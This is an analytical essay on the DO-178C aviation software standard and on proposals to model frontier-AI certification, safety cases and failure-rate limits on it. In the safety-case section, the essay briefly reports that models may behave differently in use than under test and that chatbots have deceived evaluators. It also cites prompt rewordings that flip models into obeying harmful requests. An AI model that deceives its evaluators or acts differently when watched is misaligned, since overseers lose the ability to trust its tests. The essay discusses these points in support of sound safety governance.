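# DO-178C, the aviation software standard, as a model for governing advanced AI

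## What DO-178C requires and how it fits into aircraft certification

Aviation authorities use DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, to judge whether developers took enough care with an aircraft's software. The standard lists what a developer has to show, for instance that every requirement has a test, but does not explain how to write the software. The list is longer for software whose failure could do more harm. Some writers on AI governance have proposed the standard, or the certification system around it, as a model for regulating advanced AI, while others argue that it cannot be applied to AI. Much of that disagreement depends on what the standard covers and what it leaves to other parts of aircraft certification.

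### Authors, versions and legal force

RTCA, a private not-for-profit body in the United States, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. According to RTCA's *History*, the organisation began in 1935 as the Radio Technical Committee for Aeronautics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, used it as an official advisory committee until the charter ran out in May 2018. RTCA then became an independent standards organisation, with the FAA still taking part. The standard is not free to read, and researchers joined RTCA to get access to it for the study *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019).

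The first version came out in 1982 and a revision, DO-178A, in 1985. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, followed in December 1992 and introduced the present levels A to E. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, the joint committee that worked on DO-178C from 2005 to 2011 had instructions to stay compatible with DO-178B wherever it reasonably could. DO-178C is therefore an update to a core that is more than thirty years old, and much of the new material went into separate documents on software tools, model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about programs). RTCA's *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) lists a further supplement in preparation, on off-the-shelf and open-source software.

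In the United States, the FAA recognizes DO-178C through AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which is an advisory circular. The circular describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness regulations. Nobody has to use it, but a company that does must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). In Europe, a company that uses another method must show an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval.

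That freedom is probably narrower than it sounds. Under DO-178B, an applicant who replaces an objective with another method must show that the method serves the objective's intent. Rushby (2011) pointed out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that this is difficult because the standard mostly doesn't state that intent.

### From an aircraft hazard to a software level

Regulators certify a whole aircraft or engine and judge the software as part of it rather than separately. Their approval of an aircraft design is called type certification. According to Rushby, the FAA first consults the manufacturer and settles the certification basis, which is the list of rules and special conditions that the design must meet. The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance, which for software usually includes DO-178C. The FAA also authorises single pieces of equipment, such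 as radio altimeters, but the software is still part of a unit with a defined job. This arrangement makes sense because the severity of a software failure depends on where the software is used. The same coding error could be trivial in a seat-back screen and fatal in a flight control computer.

For a function such as moving the elevators, the surfaces that pitch an aircraft's nose up and down, safety analysts ask what happens if it stops, works wrongly, or acts without a command. Malfunction and uncommanded action are often worse than loss of the function. If the worst case would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the failure condition is classed as catastrophic. The rules require a catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", which regulators' guidance puts at around one in a billion per flight hour, and they do not allow any single failure to cause it. Designers might therefore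 add a backup computer, and the analysts then repeat the analysis because the backup has hazards of its own.

The analysts continue this through systems and subsystems until they reach components that they don't break down further. They write requirements for those components, which include software, and demand a correct implementation. Two industry guidelines cover the work up to this point. ARP 4761 covers the safety assessment, and ARP 4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* identifies the current revision of ARP 4754 as ARP4754B.

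The analysis ends by giving the software a design assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how much evidence it needs. Umer (2025) notes in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* that flight control computers typically get Level A. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E.

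| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to do its job reliably | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or extra workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | 26 | 2 |
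| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to show. "With independence" means someone other than an item's author has to verify it.

Rushby's counts of 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for Levels A to D are for DO-178B. Published counts for DO-178C also differ slightly. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* gives 63 objectives at Level C, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives three more independent objectives at each level from A to D. The figure of 18 at Level B matches the detailed list in Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate ’78*, which has thirteen independence requirements that start at Level B in addition to the five from Level C.

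The biggest step in the table is from Level D to Level C, where the developer must also meet objectives for the detailed design and source code, not just the finished program. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but it requires more independent checks.

### Requirements, code and the links between them

Once the elevator software has its level, the developer writes a plan for the authority that explains how it will meet each objective. The developer chooses its own working method. Umer reports a Level A avionics project that used Scrum, a method of working in short repeated cycles, although the industry has mostly planned everything up front.

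Suppose a system requirement limits how fast the elevators may move. A high-level software requirement then requires the program to keep its commands below a stated number of degrees per second. Low-level requirements describe the calculation in enough detail to write code from, including what to do when a sensor reading is invalid. Programmers write the source code, a compiler turns it into executable code, and testers check the result with normal and abnormal inputs, partly on the same kind of computer the aircraft will use.

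Traceability means documented links through all these layers, in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links down from a system requirement to check that it was implemented and tested, or up from a piece of code to see why it is there. Code that no requirement explains is a finding even if it works, because the safety analysts assessed the functions in the requirements, and this code may do something that nobody assessed.

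Testing is a second way to find such code. Developers must write their tests from the requirements and then record which parts of the code the tests never exercised. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that an unexercised part can indicate unintended functionality or a gap in the requirements or the tests. Rushby warns against leaving such code in place even if nothing seems able to reach it, because experience has shown that it is not always truly unreachable and may then produce behaviour that the requirements never anticipated.

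Sometimes the extra behaviour is legitimate because programmers discover a need that no higher requirement covers. Under DO-178C, this need becomes a derived requirement, which the developer must send back to the safety analysts so they can look for new hazards. At Level A, the developer must also verify any instructions the compiler adds that don't correspond to the source code.

### A worked example of test coverage

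The level determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the program. At Level D, they must cover every high-level requirement. At Level C, they must also run every statement in the code. Level B adds that every decision, meaning a true-or-false expression in the code, must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Conditions are the simple true-or-false parts that make up a decision, and MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay fixed.

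NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a handbook page, has a convenient case: if the mode is STANDBY and the status is ENABLED or ACTIVE, the software shall store the current time. In symbols the decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight possible combinations of true and false. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: mode is STANDBY | B: status is ENABLED | C: status is ACTIVE | Store the time? |
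|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions needs eleven tests under NASA's rule of *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

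The example also shows that full coverage is evidence of thorough testing but not proof that the code is right. If a programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C", the software would store the time whenever the status is ACTIVE, whatever the mode. All four tests would still pass, and they would achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code too. Replacing test 2 with one in which A and B are false and C is true would expose the mistake, and that set of four would also satisfy the criterion.

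Rushby thinks MC/DC both makes the tests thorough and forces developers to write detailed requirements. Because the tests come from the requirements but have to exercise every branch of the code, the requirements must be nearly as detailed as the code. This discipline is useful but expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

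### Who checks the work

The company's own staff do the first checks. "Independence" in DO-178C means that someone other than the item's author checks it, so a colleague at the same company can do this if the company documents the separation. Quality assurance staff also check whether the developers followed their own plans.

Outside oversight takes a great deal of labour, and the FAA delegates much of it to Designated Engineering Representatives. The FAA approves these engineers, but the manufacturers or their suppliers employ them. They follow a project throughout and hold "Stage of Involvement" reviews at set points. Rushby, writing in 2011, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes made delegation a matter of public dispute, concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that company engineers know the system more intimately than an outsider could, and that delegation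 puts more people on the job. The FAA may also stay out of the liaison with the software developer altogether. Under AC 20-115D, the developer can then treat the liaison objectives as satisfied once it has produced the required documents.

At the end, the developer submits a summary of what it did and a record of the exact software version. The regulator approves the software as part of the aircraft, engine or equipment, and that approval does not automatically cover other installations. A company that wants to reuse the software elsewhere must review its service history and check that its software level is high enough for the new installation.

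### Process, argument and what AI writers borrow

DO-178C is the usual example of process-based assurance, in which confidence in a product rests on how people developed and checked it rather than on a measured failure rate. The label fits, although some of the evidence is about the product itself. When Holloway sorted the 71 objectives for Level A, 21 seemed to directly support the claim that the software is correct. Another 36 gave grounds for confidence in that claim, for example by showing that the tests covered the code, and 14 only set the context. Correctness here means agreement with the requirements, and the standard relies on a separate safety process to make sure the requirements are right.

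It is less clear why this particular set of objectives should be sufficient. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C and repeatedly found no stated reason why satisfying a group of objectives supports the conclusion drawn from it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway write that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether standards of this kind work, or even what "work" would mean.

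A safety case is a written argument by the developer, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Rushby regards a standard as a generic safety case that a committee worked out in discussion but never wrote down. A standard draws on the experience of a whole industry and sets a solid minimum. But it can fit a particular system badly without anyone noticing, because the developer only has to supply the evidence it lists.

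Writers on AI governance mostly want to borrow three features of this system: a documented process, evidence graded by the severity of possible harm, and independent checking. They often want to apply these to general-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and can do many tasks their developers did not specify. In aviation, the three features depend on each other. Grading the evidence requires a hazard analysis of a known function, and the checkers need written requirements to check against.

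## Independent approval and safety cases for frontier AI

Proposals for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often borrow two ideas from aviation. One is that a company should need an outside body's approval before it releases a product, and the other is that it should argue in writing, with evidence, that the product is safe. DO-178C provides neither by itself. Approval comes from the regulator that certifies the aircraft, and the committee behind the standard never wrote down why the evidence it lists is enough. These proposals have therefore borrowed mostly from the system around DO-178C.

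### An approval process copied from aircraft

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes an approval process for frontier models that follows FAA type certification stage by stage. A new regulator, the Federal AI Administration, would oversee any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. No known model had crossed that threshold when Salvador wrote.

The developer first applies for permission to train. Its application describes the model's design and training data, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer also predicts how capable the model will be at set points during training, with a margin of error for each. Salvador wants a check this early because a thief who copies a trained model gets everything the developer paid for, even if the model never goes on sale.

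During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model against those predictions. If a result falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its later predictions and may have to tighten security. If the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and was still improving fast, the regulator could halt the training.

Meanwhile the two sides agree on a certification basis, the list of requirements that the model must meet, and on experiments to test each one. Salvador cites two rules for airliners to show how specific these requirements are in aviation. A two-engine aircraft must have a climb gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet upwards, and emergency lighting must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must also meet "special conditions", and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. For AI, he suggests a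 limit on how often a model gives prejudiced answers in a standard bias test. A model that can browse the web might have a special condition requiring it to obey the files that websites use to restrict automated visitors.

After training, the developer runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments without saying in advance which ones, and can add tests that the developer has never seen. If the model fails, the developer can change it and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask for approval for a narrower use. If it passes, the regulator issues instructions for continued safety and a deployment card that lists the permitted uses. While the model is in service, the developer must keep testing it, report incidents and accept inspections.

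Salvador's *Certified Safe* copies the approval process in which DO-178C is used, though it never mentions the standard. Salvador grades twelve obstacles and calls five "deep", meaning that approval won't work without significant further research. Two of the five are about showing that a model is safe. Regulators don't know how to write a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, and developers lack reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one.

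In aviation, DO-178C and its companion guidelines cover much of the certification process, from hazard analysis to code testing. Salvador's plan has the stages, documents and decision points of type certification, but no equivalent of these guidelines. He says that he proposes no explicit set of requirements, and that a sufficient list would probably be longer than his report.

He has good reasons to expect that the list will be hard to write. Aviation's rules reflect decades of accidents, whereas frontier AI is only a few years old and may cause harms nobody has foreseen. Regulators may also assume that future accidents will be no worse than past ones. And a list of separate threats can miss cases in which several safeguards fail together. He warns that very specific requirements could even make matters worse by giving an illusion of safety while leaving out something important.

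The plan also has no close counterpart to the design assurance level, which depends on the harm a failure could do. Salvador's main filter is the amount of computation, which a regulator can know before training but is only a rough proxy for danger. He cites an estimate that a model with the capabilities implied by his threshold cost more than $150 million to train in 2024 and would cost only $1 million by 2028. He does suggest deployment categories, so that a model used only by a developer's trusted staff might face fewer rules on bias than a public one. This is closer to aviation's approach because it considers where the product will operate.

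### Documentation and innovation

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites DO-178C and examines when the law should hold an AI developer responsible for harm. US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, the court found that a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by operating without a working radio receiver, although this was common practice. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards may already have legal weight, and that developers who document their safety work well would be easier to oversee and less exposed to lawsuits.

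DO-178C is their model for such documentation and for "third-party validation". The comparison holds up well for documentation because DO-178C requires traceability. But "third-party validation" overstates what the standard requires, since a colleague of the engineer who did the work can do the independent checks, and the regulator delegates much of the outside review to the manufacturer's own engineers. The public also sees little of the paperwork because, as Salvador notes, the FAA protects manufacturers' design data from disclosure.

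Kierans and colleagues concede that AI differs from aviation software in important ways, because a model may gain capabilities its developer did not foresee, be dangerous while still in development, and be used in unpredictable ways. They accept that aviation's technical standards may not apply directly to AI, but they recommend the broader principles of documentation, responsibility and independent validation.

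They also claim that requirements like DO-178C's have enabled innovation in aviation instead of stifling it, because the requirements reduce uncertainty about liability. They offer no evidence for this, and the record is mixed. An example from Rushby helps their case because it shows that a major software innovation reached aircraft under strict rules. Warning systems that alert pilots to approaching ground depend on software, and they have largely eliminated a type of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

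But Rushby also says that standards change slowly and may hinder innovation, both in systems and in the methods for checking them. He thinks slow standards suit aviation because passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar and new generations arrive only every 10 or 20 years. Even in aviation, methods of writing software change faster than the standard, and 20 years passed between DO-178B and DO-178C. According to Salvador, frontier developers release a new generation of models every year or two, and the tests used to measure them become too easy within a few years. A committee working at aviation's pace would be writing rules for models no longer in use.

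Will Hunt, then a researcher linked to the University of California, Berkeley, studied companies' attempts to bring AI into aviation. Writing about his report in Fortune (2020), he called the existing safety rules "deeply incompatible with A.I." He described a project at NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, to have AI recognise when a plane had cleared the runway. Hunt considered the lack of AI safety rules the biggest obstacle for the project's leader, Andy Taylor, who told him there was no guidance or requirement he could point to. Aircraft makers were also reluctant to invest before they knew what future rules would require.

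*Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) reports Hunt's finding that aviation companies were using AI in less critical work, such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes. Long certification delayed the returns on more ambitious systems, which could be a serious problem for companies short of cash. Hunt also found little evidence that competition would push companies to neglect safety.

These findings support half of what Kierans and colleagues claim. Clear rules seem to encourage investment, and companies held back when there were none. But the older rules also kept out a technology that their drafters had not anticipated. The evidence has limits. It dates from 2020, and both the FAA and EASA have since published AI roadmaps. The NATS project also concerned ground equipment, which has its own document, DO-278A. And Hunt describes certification as an analysis of every possible input and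 output, which overstates what DO-178C requires. Its coverage rules exist partly so that testers don't have to try every combination.

### Fixed standards and safety cases

A safety case could avoid some of these delays because the developer writes an argument for its own system instead of waiting for a committee to update a list. Rushby thinks an explicit case can give stronger assurance than a general standard, and at lower cost, since the developer can skip work that doesn't matter for that system. A safety case also leaves more room for new methods.

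However, a safety case may be badly argued, and it lacks the collective experience behind a standard. Rushby's example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. It found that many of the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and it missed serious dangers.

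A standard can have a weak argument too, but the weakness is harder to see. This was part of the reason for Explicate '78, the NASA project in which Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C. They worked upwards from Level D, where the argument is simplest:

1. The software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements. As evidence, the developer shows that they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to them.
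2. The finished program satisfies those software requirements.
3. The program is therefore correct with respect to its system requirements.
4. A separate safety process has made sure that the system requirements include everything needed for safety, so the program is acceptably safe.

The last step matters a lot, because without that separate process software can be correct and still unsafe. Holloway and Graydon add that in some industries software developers write their own requirements, and that such a community "would not be well-served by adopting DO-178C alone". AI developers largely decide for themselves what their models should and shouldn't do, so the warning seems to apply to them.

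The project also showed how hard it is to recover the reasons for a standard afterwards. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members mostly agreed that the objectives were needed, but they often disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives belonged at which level. Holloway and Graydon therefore refused to guess at missing reasons. They also found that nobody can judge whether the evidence for a given level is enough without the details of an actual project. They thought this gave some support to the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of specific products.

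An AI regulator could combine the two approaches, as Salvador's plan already does to some extent. The plan has a fixed list of requirements, but where a requirement is too abstract for a single test, the developer has to make a structured argument that the model meets it.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI researchers have adopted the form of the safety case fairly directly. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, divide a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", and the scope specifies the system and conditions the case covers. Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, argue that writing and reviewing safety cases would help developers keep their existing safety commitments.

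Some researchers also draw the safety argument as a tree using Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers have used for aircraft, submarines and railways. Suppose the top claim is that a model will not help an amateur build a biological weapon. The next level might list the stages where the amateur would need help, such as obtaining materials and growing a pathogen. Under each stage, the developer would put test results showing that the model gives no useful assistance. The testers have to try hard to get the model to help, because a poor performance by the model may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the argument, for instance by naming a stage that the developer left out.

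*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments that could support the top claim. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If a model could cause one, its developer has to argue that outside controls would stop it, or that the model can be trusted to behave well despite its abilities. These arguments are harder to support with tests, because a model that behaves well under test may behave differently in use. Salvador cites experiments in which chatbots deceived their evaluators.

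Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of emptying the term "safety case" of its meaning. They see this as part of a wider "safety revisionism", in which AI companies and AI safety organisations replace established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. Confusion over terms is certainly a risk. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which compares AI with the engineering of critical systems, warns that words such as "hazard", "risk" and "confidence" mean different things in different communities. It follows the classical usage, in which safety concerns harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns harm the surroundings may do to the system.

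The charge seems too sweeping for work like Buhl and colleagues', which keeps the traditional structure. It is stronger against a company that calls a collection of test results a safety case without stating what the model is for or how much risk is acceptable. Holloway and Graydon drop the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from a common definition of a safety case, because a document can be a safety case and still be a bad one. On that view, calling a document a safety case does very little to show that its argument is sound. Someone with the skill and authority to reject the argument still has to examine it, and the Nimrod accident shows what can happen when nobody does so properly.

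### The Boeing 737 MAX and the new AI auditors

When Rushby wrote in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s in certain manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. In both crashes, one sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified.

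The mistake was made earlier, in the safety assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as Major, two grades below Catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly, but its simulator tests did not reproduce the sensor failure, which set off several other alarms at the same time. The Major classification meant that a function relying on one sensor could pass, because the rule that no single failure may cause a condition applies only to catastrophic conditions.

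DO-178C gives a developer little protection against this kind of error, because it takes both the software level and the system requirements from the safety assessment. In January 2018, months before the first crash, Holloway and Graydon warned that if those requirements are bad, following the standard may just produce software that implements them correctly.

Independent approval did not provide the protection it should have in the case of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to a Boeing unit authorised to act on its behalf, and its own staff received information about MCAS in fragments. Delegation left the FAA without enough knowledge to question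 Boeing's engineers, although the argument for delegating is that company engineers know the system best.

Salvador uses the 737 MAX mainly as an example of a company misleading its regulator, and Boeing did agree in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion over a US fraud conspiracy charge. But honest engineers could also have misjudged how pilots would react. His plan is open to the same kind of error, because the developer's predictions of a model's capabilities help determine how much safety and security the regulator demands. The regulator would check those predictions during training, which is better than accepting them once at the start. Salvador also recommends the FAA's process by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, but that figure leaves out the people who died abroad on the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

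In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before there is a common standard to audit against.

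Even then, a standard for internal controls would cover only how a company runs itself. An auditor could use it to check whether staff follow the company's safety procedures, much as quality assurance staff do under DO-178C. To judge whether those procedures make a particular model safe, the auditor would need agreed requirements for the model or a safety case. The auditor would also need enough access and expertise to challenge the company's account of the hazards, which is where the FAA fell short with MCAS.

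## Borrowing aviation's one-in-a-billion failure limit

An auditor's job would be simpler if regulators set a maximum failure rate and developers had to show that their systems stayed below it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI this way. Their main example borrows aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Aviation applies that limit to aircraft systems, but DO-178C sets no failure rate for software.

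### A limit set before testing

Levy and Perl complain that AI rules such as the EU AI Act ask developers to control risk without giving a number for acceptable risk. They don't think ordinary benchmarks can supply one. They cite research in which small changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

In this procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. For a car's camera, that range might include a certain amount of glare. The developer then uses two sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

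This approach has advantages. How much risk to accept is a question of values, and Levy and Perl want the authority to answer it in public before anyone sees the test results. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. The tools also work without access to a model's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test after every update, although it would need the model's confidence score for each possible answer, not just the answer the model gives.

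### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first tool for classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list. It tests the network around a single input, such as a photograph:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the photograph, keeping each change within the permitted size.
2. Run the copies through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
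3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again. If that fails too, stop without a result.
4. Use the average and spread of the scores to calculate how often a wrong label would pass a chosen confidence threshold.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores averaged about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.60 was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4 per cent of a normal curve lies beyond that point, and this was the estimated failure probability.

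The normal curve lets RoMA estimate the rate of rare failures from a few hundred or a thousand samples, without having to observe enough failures to count. This works only if the scores fit the curve. In a standard set of 10,000 small test images, fewer than 13 per cent gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. With it, RoMA produced a result in 82 per cent of runs in one experiment and 90 per cent in another.

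In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended the method from single images to whole categories, such as aeroplanes or cats. They ran RoMA on 100 images per category and averaged the results, getting scores between 99.52 and 99.91 per cent. They bounded the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to fall from the true value, and chose a margin of 5 percentage points. Even the best score therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent.

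Even that claim depends on the normal curve. Hoeffding's inequality requires lower and upper limits on each sample's value, and a robustness score can be anything from 0 to 1. With those limits, 100 images are too few, because the inequality allows up to a 61 per cent chance that the average overstates the true score by more than 0.05. gRoMA gets much smaller chances by assuming that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their average.

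gRoMA also skips any image that the network gets wrong before anyone alters it. The network in the experiment had a test accuracy of 93.7 per cent, so it misclassified about one ordinary image in sixteen, and none of those errors lowered its robustness score. Levy and Perl keep this rule in their proposal. If a car's camera missed a pedestrian in a perfectly clear image, the miss would not count, which is hard to reconcile with their promise of a bound on the system's "true failure rate".

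### Reported accuracy and the braking example

Levy and Perl report that RoMA comes within 1 per cent of exact calculations. The figure comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared the two methods on six small artificial networks. Those networks failed on between 11 and 95 per cent of inputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about RoMA's accuracy for rare failures. In four of the six cases, RoMA overestimated the network's robustness. Levy and Perl's summary also gives the impression that the check covered ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. However, the exact calculation ran out of time on all five ACAS Xu networks, so there were no exact results to compare with RoMA's.

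A second check used a small language model that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. The researchers replaced letters to imitate typing errors. The scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation, so the method's formal guarantee did not apply. RoMA still came close, estimating the model's robustness at 94.44 per cent from a sample of 500 sentences, compared with 94.61 per cent from an exhaustive count. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, such as choosing between two models, but it is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

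Levy and Perl illustrate their certificate with an automatic emergency braking system. They divide the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour between glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. If glare is present for 1% of driving time and is allotted half the limit, the system could fail at a rate of up to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour during glare.

The budget is a sensible way to organise the problem, but the example includes no actual braking network, test images or measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work. They also say the example validates the method's statistical properties under industrially realistic conditions, but it cannot do that without data.

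### Where one in a billion comes from

Rushby explains the figure with a calculation. Suppose an airliner type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 ways for a catastrophe to happen. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 1 in 10⁹ per flight hour (10⁷ hours × 100 conditions).

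Another explanation starts from the accident record. An earlier generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Dividing that rate among 100 failure conditions again gives 10⁻⁹.

Airlines now fly thousands of aircraft of some types, so the first calculation no longer describes a real fleet, and regulators keep the number as a convention. The number would suit cars even less. Ten million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would total three billion hours, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean about three failures a year. An authority following aviation's reasoning would have to redo the calculation for the product it regulates.

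The number also has a limited role in aviation. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its current guidance on system safety, describes such figures as aids to engineering judgment and says that numerical analysis alone is generally not enough.

To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers usually combine components rather than test one for billions of hours. If two units each have a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour, and fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. This works for parts that wear out at random. But two computers running the same faulty program will both fail when they receive the input that triggers the fault, so the second computer gives no protection against that fault.

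For this reason, aviation handles software errors differently. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes DO-178C's warning that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The FAA's guidance likewise distinguishes errors in requirements, design and implementation from failures. For complex systems, it relies on development assurance, such as DO-178, to find these errors, and nobody tests the software to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

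### Why more checking might mean fewer failures

The safety analysis sets a lower maximum failure rate for more dangerous failures, yet the higher assurance levels in DO-178C only require more evidence that the software is correct. It is unclear why more evidence of correctness should justify a claim about a failure rate, a question Rushby thinks has received too little attention.

His answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, uses the idea of perfect software. Perfect software would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. This is more than being correct, because correct software can still follow a bad requirement. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but thorough checking can make it more likely. The chance of failure then has a simple bound:

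P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Industries put their effort into different parts of this formula. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect and test it heavily, typically to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation doesn't count this kind of testing as evidence. It assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it relies entirely on making imperfection unlikely.

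If the safety record showed that Level A software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, DO-178B would have to make the chance of imperfection about 10⁻⁹. Rushby doubts the record is that good, because software had contributed to several incidents and one accident with serious injuries. This suggested to him an overall failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive system testing, which might hold the chance of failure for imperfect software to 10⁻³. The standard itself may then deliver only about a 10⁻⁴ chance of imperfection, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. These estimates are rough, and Rushby admits that he skips some difficulties in converting failures per demand to failures per hour.

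The standard's safety record is good but hard to interpret. Levy and Perl repeat Rushby's finding that no passenger crash had been attributed to software as if it still held in 2026, although his paper predates the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Rushby concluded that nobody knows exactly how well the standard works, or why. Experienced companies and a strong safety culture may explain part of the record.

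*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) found no public data on the defect rates achieved at each level. It cites one study of military aircraft software in which code analysis found no significant difference in anomalies between Levels A and B. Pilots have rescued aircraft from faulty automation, as when the crew of a Boeing 777 disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels proposed verifying existing open-source software to each level in turn and counting the defects found. That experiment would help anyone who wants to copy the levels for AI.

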